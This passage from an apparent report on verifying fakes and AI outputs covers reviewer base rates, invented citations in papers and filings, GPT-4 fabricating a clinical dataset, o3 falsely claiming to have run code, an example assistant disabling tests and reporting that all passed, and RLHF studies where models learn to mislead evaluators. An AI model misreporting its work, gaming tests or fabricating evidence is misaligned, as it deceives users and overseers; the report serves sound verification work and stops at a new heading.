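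Some of these misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar search with 20 young adults and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 31% at 2% prevalence. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Participants had evidently often noticed the tool but answered "absent" out of habit. The rise in misses at low prevalence has been harder to remove in more difficult searches, such as simulated airport X-rays.

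One type of target can also be rare compared with other targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. The searches came from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A claims handler who often sees fake receipts might similarly overlook a fake death certificate.

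The evidence from radiologists is mixed. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at around 20 to 30%, and suggests that the rarity of cancer might explain about half of those misses. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study in which prevalence did not significantly affect accuracy. They point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their own volunteers took under three seconds per picture.

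Rarity can also make people more suspicious when they don't learn of their mistakes. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked people whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue, then cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. With feedback on each answer, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue, and without it they became more willing. Discriminability hardly changed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback shows people how many of their mistakes are false alarms, whereas people without it notice only that they rarely answer "blue" and try to make up for it.

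*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended this to visual search. When targets were rare, people missed a larger share of them if they got feedback. Without feedback, they raised more false alarms, but their miss rate did not reliably change. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed more rare targets even without feedback, but they had seen a notice of how common the tools would be, which may have had a similar effect to feedback.

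Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, found that people missed a larger share of AI fakes when fakes were rarer, which is called a low-prevalence effect. The fakes were short face-swap videos. One group of 180 people judged a set in which half of the videos were fake, and another 180 judged a set in which a fifth were. Both groups learned after every video whether they had been right. The first group caught 73.3% of the fakes and the second caught 54.8%. The second group was no worse at telling real videos from fake ones, but it was more inclined to answer "real". The published version of the study, *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024), reports a median judging time of 2.8 seconds in the first group.

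The 1% example may therefore be too optimistic. If the radiologists' criterion shifted as much as the video viewers' did, the signal detection formulas predict that they would catch about 27% of the fakes and reject about 2.7% of the genuine X-rays. About 9% of their "fake" verdicts would be right instead of 6%, but they would miss 73 of the 100 fakes instead of 55. Reviewers who get no feedback might instead raise more false alarms, which could push the share of correct "fake" verdicts below 6%.

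Few remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt by Wolfe and others to reduce the effect with methods such as making people slow down or search in pairs. Only inserting short runs of trials with frequent targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets. An employer could copy this by regularly giving reviewers a batch with many known fakes and telling them the answers. However, the method also increased false alarms, so it suits organisations that can check flagged items cheaply.

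### Software flags at low prevalence

Bayes' rule also applies to software. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detection programs on 48 western blots made with ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones from papers published in 2015. He then calculated how far an editor could trust the programs' flags, depending on how common fakes are.

| Program | Fakes called fake | Genuine blots called fake | Flags that are right at 10% prevalence | Flags that are right at 0.5% prevalence |
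|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 45.8% | 19% | 1.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 12.5% | 14% (calculated) | 0.8% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 58.3% | 12% (calculated) | 0.6% |

Is It AI? missed only two of the 48 fakes, but if one blot in 200 were fake, an editor who relied on it would wrongly suspect about 95 genuine blots for every fake it caught.

Nobody knows how many published blots are AI-generated, and Gosselin uses 0.5% only as a plausible figure. He also cites projections that put inappropriate image manipulation of any sort at 5 to 30%. Even if 30% of blots were fake, slightly fewer than half of the blots flagged by Is It AI? would be fake.

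A program's error rates can also change with how someone prepares an image. Each test image showed four columns of the blot, called lanes. When Gosselin cropped the images to two lanes, Is It AI? caught only 58% of the fakes but wrongly flagged only 8% of the genuine blots. It was still right 75% of the time overall, and it ranked fakes above genuine blots about as well as before. Cropping mainly lowered the program's scores for all the images, so fewer passed Gosselin's 50% threshold.

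These were free programs from 2024, and better ones exist, at least for text. But when fakes are rare, even a very good detector's flags are unreliable. If 1% of texts are AI-written, and a program flags all of them but only one in 200 human-written texts, about a third of the texts it flags are human-written.

Gosselin suggests that editors use software only on papers that already look suspicious, for example because their authors have had several articles retracted. The prevalence of fakes should be higher among those papers. If it were 50%, about 68% of the flags from Is It AI? would be right. But a fake in an ordinary-looking paper would never reach the software.

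### Combining several reviewers

An organisation can ask several people to review the same item and decide how many must call it fake before it acts. Suppose five reviewers each catch 45% of the fakes and wrongly call 7.6% of the genuine items fake. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't make the others more likely to make it too.

| Rule for calling an item fake | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | "Fake" verdicts that are right at 1% prevalence |
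|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 45% | 7.6% | 6% |
| Any of five reviewers | 95% | 33% | 3% |
| At least two of five | 74% | 5% | 13% |
| Majority of five | 41% | 0.4% | 51% |

The majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, but it catches slightly fewer fakes than one reviewer working alone. A majority vote exaggerates whichever answer individuals give more often. Each reviewer misses more than half of the fakes, so on average only 2.25 of the five reviewers identify a fake, short of the three needed for a majority. Adding reviewers makes this worse, and a majority vote among 25 would catch only about 31% of fakes.

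A majority vote increases the hit rate only if individual hit rates exceed one half, and it reduces false alarms only if individual false alarm rates are below one half. For example, if each of five reviewers caught 60% of the fakes, a majority vote would catch 68%. The five skilled readers of AI text met both conditions easily, so their majority vote could be almost perfect.

People judging faces often fail the first condition. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that, in an experiment on five-minute training, untrained participants with ordinary ability caught 31% of the synthetic faces. If five people with that hit rate judged each face independently, a majority vote would catch about 18%.

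Requiring two flags out of five would catch more fakes and reject fewer genuine items than relying on one reviewer. An organisation can choose the number of flags that suits its reviewers, even if that is less than a majority. But no rule can help if reviewers call fakes and genuine items "fake" equally often, as the biomedical researchers did with altered research figures, because their combined answers would still flag both equally often.

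The table overstates the benefit of extra reviewers if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if half of the fakes have a flaw that each reviewer notices 90% of the time and the other half have no visible flaw, each reviewer still has a hit rate of 45%, but acting on any flag would catch only 50% of the fakes instead of 95%. If reviewers also tend to mistake the same unusual genuine items for fakes, a majority will reject most of those items, and the false alarm rate will stay near 7.6% instead of falling to 0.4%. A majority vote would have rejected the genuine helicopter photograph, because nearly everyone took it for a fake.

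The video experiment by Josephs and colleagues shows how large this loss can be. When half of the videos were fake, individuals were right 72.9% of the time, and the majority was right on 84% of the videos. If 15 people with the same individual accuracy had judged each video and their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Some videos must therefore have misled most viewers.

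In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Dolan reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognisers significantly improved accuracy, while combining those of ordinary volunteers made no difference. Individually, the volunteers had performed close to chance, so there was almost no correct tendency to strengthen.

A second reviewer helps most with mistakes the first made by chance. Wolfe (2024) found that most misses in a simple search for letters were random, and suggests having two observers look at each item if the same is true of more important tasks. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes a search in which people shown the same picture twice missed targets both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. A second reviewer may notice a crooked seal that a tired first reviewer missed,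 but won't help if a good matched fake contains no flaw that either can find.

Reviewers should record their verdicts before they discuss an item, or they may copy one another's mistakes. They are also less likely to make the same mistakes if they have different knowledge or do different checks. For example, a radiologist and a clerk who calls the hospital will probably miss different fakes.

### Costs and thresholds

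How sure an organisation should be before it rejects an item depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Rejection is the better choice when

probability of fake × cost of accepting a fake > probability of genuine × cost of rejecting a genuine item

The two sides are equal when the probability of a fake is

cost of rejecting a genuine item ÷ (cost of rejecting a genuine item + cost of accepting a fake)

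Suppose an insurer loses £500 when it pays a claim based on a fake X-ray, and refusing an honest claim does £2,000 of harm, counting the claimant's distress, the appeal and the damage to the insurer's reputation. The insurer should then refuse a claim only if the X-ray is at least 80% likely to be fake (2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 500)). When 1% of X-rays are fake, one that a reviewer flags is only about 6% likely to be fake. If the insurer refused every flagged claim in the earlier example, it would save £22,500 on the 45 fakes but do about £1.5 million of harm by refusing 752 honest claims.

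A check requires a much lower probability of fakery than a refusal does, because the insurer can check a scan without refusing the claim. Suppose the insurer can pay £20 to ask the hospital whether the scan is genuine and get a reliable answer. The check is worthwhile if the X-ray is more than 4% likely to be fake, since 4% of £500 is £20. A 6% probability therefore justifies a check but is far too low to justify a refusal. The X-rays that reviewers pass are only 0.6% likely to be fake, so checking all of them would cost more than it saved, though checking a random sample would still help estimate how common fakes are.

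How readily reviewers should flag an item also depends on these costs. The next table compares cautious reviewers, who perform like the radiologists, with more suspicious ones. The suspicious reviewers have the same d′ but favour neither answer, so they catch 74% of the fakes and flag 26% of the genuine X-rays. The insurer checks every flagged X-ray and refuses only the claims with confirmed fakes. The table shows savings per 10,000 claims at 1% prevalence, after subtracting the cost of the checks.

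| What the insurer checks | Number of checks | Net saving if each claim is worth £500 | Net saving if each claim is worth £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged by cautious reviewers | 797 | £7,000 | £209,000 |
| X-rays flagged by more suspicious reviewers | 2,648 | −£16,000 | £317,000 |
| Every X-ray | 10,000 | −£150,000 | £300,000 |

With small claims, the insurer does best with reviewers who are cautious about flagging X-rays, and more suspicious reviewers would cost it money. With claims ten times as large, it should ask reviewers to flag anything slightly doubtful. With much larger claims, even the 0.6% risk that an X-ray passed by reviewers is fake would justify checking every X-ray.

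Whoever sets the threshold may be harmed by only one of the two kinds of mistake. An insurer that counts its own losses but not an honest claimant's distress will refuse claims on weaker evidence than it should. An accusation of fraud can do far more damage than a refusal, because an innocent person may lose a job or be prosecuted. If a false accusation does 20 times as much harm as a missed fake, the accuser should be more than 95% sure (20 ÷ 21).

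A failed check may not justify a refusal, because genuine scans can fail checks too. Suppose the hospital never confirms a fake scan but also fails to confirm 2% of genuine ones because it has lost the files. A failed confirmation is 50 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine scan, so it multiplies the odds of a fake by 50. For a flagged X-ray, the probability of a fake rises from 6% to about 75%, assuming lost files are unrelated to whether reviewers flag an X-ray. That is still below the insurer's 80% threshold, so the insurer should ask for the original file or other evidence before refusing the claim.

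## Checking references, data and reports of work in AI outputs

Reviewers who know that an AI system wrote a document still have to find out whether its contents are real. Suppose a language model has summarised the research on a treatment. The summary includes 40 references, a table of patients' results and a closing note that the model ran the calculations twice. Even if some of the articles or patients did not exist, or the model never ran the calculations, the text would look the same.

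### How a model invents things in the correct form

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* identifies this as the root cause of invented references. In a reference to an article on eye surgery, for example, the model is likely to produce a surname, then a title with the field's usual words, a journal that publishes such work and a volume number that fits the year. If a real article is prominent enough in the training text, its actual details may be the most likely continuation. Otherwise the model still produces likely text, which may describe an article that doesn't exist. The format is right in both cases because the training text contains so many references.

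The same process can produce a table of believable blood pressures or a sentence that programmers write every day, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed". In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) use "fabrication" for the creation of sources, data or documents that don't exist, and add that such output implies no human-like deceptive intent in the model. A person who knowingly presents it as genuine does intend to deceive.

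Early chatbots often invented references. *AI-assisted peer review* cites a test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Many of the references to real works also contained substantial errors. Newer models did not always do better. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), only 40–50% of the references GPT-4o gave in a large test existed. The fabrication rate depends heavily on the model, the subject and the prompt.

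Giving a model a search tool reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search a database before answering.

### Invented references that passed peer review

Three to five researchers reviewed each of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, scanned 4,841 of them for references that its program could not find in databases or on the web. Its staff then checked the flagged references and confirmed 100 invented ones in 53 papers.

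Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 fake references by type. Two thirds were wholly invented, and 27 mixed real and invented details, such as a real group of authors with a paper they had not written. Some should have been obvious, including one that gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". Peer reviewers don't routinely check references, so these reviewers may well have missed the fakes because they never looked.

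About a third of the 100 references had a link or identifier that led to a real but unrelated paper (four as the main fault and 29 as a secondary one). Someone who clicks the link and sees a real paper may not check any further. Ansari also reports that every reference combined several faults, but the study's method assigned each reference both a main and a secondary category, so this finding may reflect the method more than the references.

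Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references rose from three in one conference's 2025 proceedings to 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

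Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the largest audit of individual references, which covers biomedicine, in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises the main results in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The team's software compared 97.1 million references with the records that their identifiers pointed to, then searched several databases for those that didn't match. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

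Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to trace 111 million references from three preprint servers and from PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical papers that Topaz's team also used. They estimated that these collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. For PubMed Central, they put the rate in August 2025 at 0.27% of references. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the 51 per 10,000 that the *Lancet* audit found at the end of that year.

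Most of this gap probably comes from how the two teams counted. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, leaving out more than 28 million. According to *Practical Neurology*, the team estimated that 91% of its flags were correct but did not estimate how many fabricated references it had missed. The audit's total is therefore best read as a minimum.

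Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before ChatGPT and attributed the excess to AI, rather than classifying references one by one. Their estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more obscure sources. But the method treats a title as real if several papers cite it, so it would miss fabricated titles that were widely copied. Both audits found the sharpest rise in mid-2024, and that finding is more reliable than either total.

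Moderators and journals failed to remove most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv, a preprint server, got past its moderators. When they followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the untraceable references remained. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit.

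An invented reference doesn't prove that the author used AI carelessly, or at all. Ansari traced one to the first version of an earlier preprint, and a model may have learned it there. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors also copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, which can also contain invented ones. They advise against penalising authors on this evidence alone.

### Invented cases in court filings

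Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It had 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports 2,184 by 10 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Not every case led to a penalty. The list can't measure how common invented citations are, because it includes only those that somebody caught and a court discussed.

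In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking the same system to produce its source therefore doesn't show that the source exists.

Asking an AI to review the work can also fail. In a trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without personally checking the citations. After he filed more fake citations, the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the fakes.

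Having the staff to check citations doesn't guarantee that a large firm will check them. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with invented and misquoted authorities. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the firm trained lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Nobody had followed the policy, and the firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* puts the total at around three dozen errors, including some clerical mistakes unrelated to AI.

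Opposing lawyers found the errors in that motion, as they did in the trademark case. They have a good reason to look up each cited case, because showing that one doesn't exist helps their side. Peer reviewers and colleagues asked to glance over a report don't have that incentive.

### Opening the source

A reviewer can check whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that a tool called CiteTracer checks these separately. Most of the audits above checked only whether the source exists. Zhao and colleagues think real sources that don't support the claim are more common than nonexistent sources and harder to detect.

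| Fault | What a quick look finds | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The work doesn't exist | A well-formed reference | Looking for it in the journal issue or court records |
| The link leads to another work | A real paper | Comparing the title and authors with the reference |
| The quotation is invented | The right work | Searching its full text for the quoted words |
| The work doesn't support the claim | The right work, on the right topic | Finding and reading the passage |

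For example, an AI-written report cites a trial for the claim that a new dressing halves the rate of infection. The trial is real, its title and authors match the reference, and infections did fall with the dressing, but only from 4% to 3%. A reviewer who checks the reference without reading the result will miss the error.

The reviewer should write down the page where the supporting passage appears. This takes a few seconds and lets a supervisor see that someone made the check, which a policy like Sullivan & Cromwell's can't show by itself. It also helps to have the AI supply the supporting sentence with each reference, as long as the reviewer then searches for that sentence in the source.

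A search result does not prove that a work exists. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially added the fake decision's full text and linked its citations to other fake cases. The companies corrected this within days. A similar problem is developing more slowly in Google Scholar, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

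A cited work may exist even if it isn't at the given address. *MuninAI* cites a study of 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate part of a machine-written reference. The reviewer should search for the title and authors before accusing anyone of inventing a reference.

### When a sample of references is enough

Opening every source takes time, so reviewers often check a few and trust the rest. How well this works depends on how many references are invented. Say that a report has 40 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer picks ten at random. The reviewer finds neither invention only if both are among the 30 unchecked references. The first has a 30 in 40 chance of being there, and the second then has a 29 in 39 chance:

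(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) = 55.8%

The reviewer therefore has about a 44% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40.

| References checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding any if 1 is invented | If 2 are invented | If 8 are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | almost 100% |

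Checking a small random sample of references will usually expose a document that contains many fakes. In the trademark brief, 14 of the 60 cases were fake, so looking up ten at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In one article in the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references were fake, and checking three would have given about the same chance. But 91% of the affected papers in that audit had only one or two invented references, and a check of ten references would miss them in most such papers.

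Finding no fakes in a sample is also weaker evidence about the remaining references than people may expect. Even if nine of the 40 references were invented, someone who checked ten at random would find nothing wrong about 5% of the time.

Checking everything often costs little. A reviewer whose time costs £40 an hour might take three minutes to confirm that a source exists and 15 minutes to find and read the supporting passage. At that rate, confirming that all 40 sources exist would take two hours and cost £80, and reading the passages would take ten hours and cost £400. By the reasoning in the section on decisions, if one reference in 20 is invented, the £2 check on each is worthwhile when relying on an invented one would do more than £40 of harm. If one in 20 fails to support its claim, the £10 check on each is worthwhile when relying on such a reference would do more than £200 of harm.

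Lawyers' time costs more, but their mistakes do too. The judge in the trademark case accepted an hourly rate of $575 for the lawyer who found the fakes. At that rate, spending two minutes looking up each of the 60 cases would have cost $1,150.

Software can reduce the work of the first check even further. Sakai and colleagues used a program to extract about 740,000 references and flag titles it couldn't match, so a person had to look at only about one in 180. The program flagged only references that mentioned certain conferences or arXiv, so a broader search would flag more.

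Only one in ten of these flagged papers contained an invented reference, because the program often misread a PDF or failed to match a real title. The share rose from about 5% of papers with a single flag to 77% of those with four or more, because such errors rarely happen several times in one paper. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a similar yield, with 30 of 464 candidates confirmed as invented.

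A sensible approach is to have software look up every reference, then have a reviewer search for any it can't find and read the passages behind the most important claims. The reviewer can sample the remaining passages at random rather than by how doubtful they look. One invented reference in the sample is reason enough to check the rest or send the document back.

An organisation can also use sampling to estimate how often its AI system invents references across hundreds of reports. Sampling isn't enough for a court filing or a clinical guideline, where a single invented source can do serious harm.

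### Data made to order

In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that a language model could invent a clinical dataset to support a chosen conclusion (*Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research*). They used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, and asked it for data on patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea at the front of the eye. The data had to favour an operation that replaces only the front layers of the cornea over one that replaces its full thickness.

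GPT-4 produced records for 160 men and 140 women in which one operation led to better eyesight and scan results than the other. A genuine trial published in 2010 found that the two operations had similar results for up to two years.

The journal *Nature* asked two researchers at the University of Manchester, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the data for signs of fabrication. Many patients had a first name that didn't fit their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8, although the last digits should be spread fairly evenly in a real group of adults. The patients' measurements before surgery were also unrelated to those after it, although in real patients the two are usually related to some degree. A program that draws each column separately can give both groups the requested averages and still leave out that relation.

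Such statistical screening is only a stricter kind of plausibility check, and it finds much less when the forger knows what it looks for. Taloni and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They had GPT-4o make 12 datasets and ran 304 statistical tests on them. About a third of the tests found signs of fabrication, such as first visits at weekends and ages that didn't fit the dates of birth. The researchers then built a customised version of the model with instructions to avoid such mistakes. In 12 new datasets from this version, only about 5% of the tests found signs of fabrication.

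A reviewer can also recompute the results from the raw data. If an AI-written report states that average blood pressure fell by 12 points in 80 patients, the reviewer can calculate the average from the original measurements. This exposes a wrong or invented summary of real data, even one that looks reasonable, but the check won't catch invented raw data, because a spreadsheet fabricated to match the report will produce the reported results.

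The reviewer therefore has to get the measurements from a source the report's author doesn't control, such as the clinic's own system or the measuring device's saved files. If checking the whole dataset is impractical, the reviewer can choose a few patients at random and ask the clinic to confirm their records. If the whole dataset is invented, the first request should show it, but if someone has changed the results of five patients in 100, checking five records will find a changed one only about 23% of the time.

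People can also receive invented data without asking for it, for instance when a model never received the file it was meant to analyse. OpenAI tested a similar situation by asking models about charts it had removed, and published the results with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Before trusting any figures, a user should confirm that the system opened the file, for example by asking for the contents of a particular row and comparing them with the original.

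### Reports of work that nobody did

AI systems increasingly carry out tasks and then describe what they did. The description is also generated text, and the way it is generated does not guarantee that it matches the actions.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, examined a pre-release version of o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. In another it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error instead of admitting that it hadn't run a test. If a reviewer asks a model whether it really did the work it reports, the reply may be a more detailed fabrication.

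Transluce suggested several causes. One was that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier in a conversation, so it lacked the information needed to explain how it had got an answer. Training may also have rewarded convincing answers, a possibility the next section discusses. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3, a published report on its tests of the model, that o3 makes more claims than its predecessor o1, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones.

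OpenAI later estimated how often such things happen in ordinary use. In figures published with GPT-5, it reported that 4.8% of o3's responses in a large set of typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's when it reasoned before answering. The category includes false statements about actions and other misrepresentations. These are the company's own measurements, and they may be out of date because newer models have replaced both. At the 2.1% rate, someone who relies on 50 such answers a day would get about one that is deceptive.

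It is hard to tell whether the models intend any of this. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a project that has run 16 models as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The project's staff saw clearly self-serving falsehoods, but had not noticed any agent state an intention to lie in its written reasoning. They mention that other experiments have found such cases, though rarely. Intent makes little difference to a reviewer, who checks for lies and mistakes in the same way.

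A reader can check a report of work by rerunning the work or reading the execution record, the log the computer keeps of the commands it ran and what they returned. The record has to come from that computer, because text in the model's answer that looks like a log may also be invented.

Suppose an AI coding assistant reports that it has repaired a billing program and that all 48 tests pass. The reviewer opens the log on the company's server and finds that only 41 tests ran, because the assistant had switched off seven. The reviewer then restores the original tests, runs all 48 on a clean copy of the program, and sees five fail. Rerunning only the assistant's version would have shown no failures, so comparing the tests with their earlier version was essential. Running the tests took a few minutes of computer time, so there is no reason to check only a sample.

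Long calculations may take too much computing to repeat in full, but a reviewer can rerun a randomly chosen part and compare the output with the saved results. Small differences may be due to chance if the program uses random numbers and the record doesn't include the starting value (the seed) that makes the sequence repeatable.

Some work can't be rerun. If an assistant reports that it emailed a supplier, the reviewer can look in the sent folder or ask the supplier. If it reports that it read all 40 articles before summarising them, the reviewer can check the record of files it opened to see whether any are missing. That record doesn't show whether it summarised the articles correctly, so the reviewer still has to read them to check.

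## Reviewing systems trained on human approval

Rerunning a test or opening a source is an effective check no matter how convincing an answer looks. People who rate answers for AI companies often have no time for such checks. Their ratings shape the systems, so the kinds of mistakes they overlook during training can become more common in the answers that reviewers see later.

### How training on approval works

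The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, people compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Next, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use a reward model because paying people to rate every answer would be too expensive.

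A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

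The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only if raters notice it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives invented references as an example. Raters must check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and preference training skips that expensive step. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well on a stand-in measure but does worse on the goal that the measure stands for.

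Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 30% are plainly wrong and 20% are convincingly wrong. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 80% of the convincingly wrong ones. Training could then change the model in either of two ways.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 67% | 44% |
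| Plain errors become convincing errors | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| Plain errors become correct answers | 80% | 88% | 80% |

Both changes raise approval by about the same amount, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell them apart. Correct answers get slightly more approval, so training favors them when the model can find them. When the questions are too hard, the model can raise approval only by making its errors more convincing. The last column matters most to reviewers because, even when training makes the model much better, the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

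### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. In one task, a small language model, Llama 2 7B, answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose one of two possible answers to each question and argue for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

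In the other task, a small model wrote Python programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write tests for it. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average).

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated the students in a pilot, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

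Evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
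| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that evaluators recognised as wrong fell from about 70% to 52%. In one reading condition, they did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

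The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training changed the kinds of wrong answers the models gave. The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but before training its arguments were sometimes nonsensical or switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabrications more believable, such as precise economic statistics that persuaded one evaluator. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so the student evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

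When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### A partial replication that went the other way

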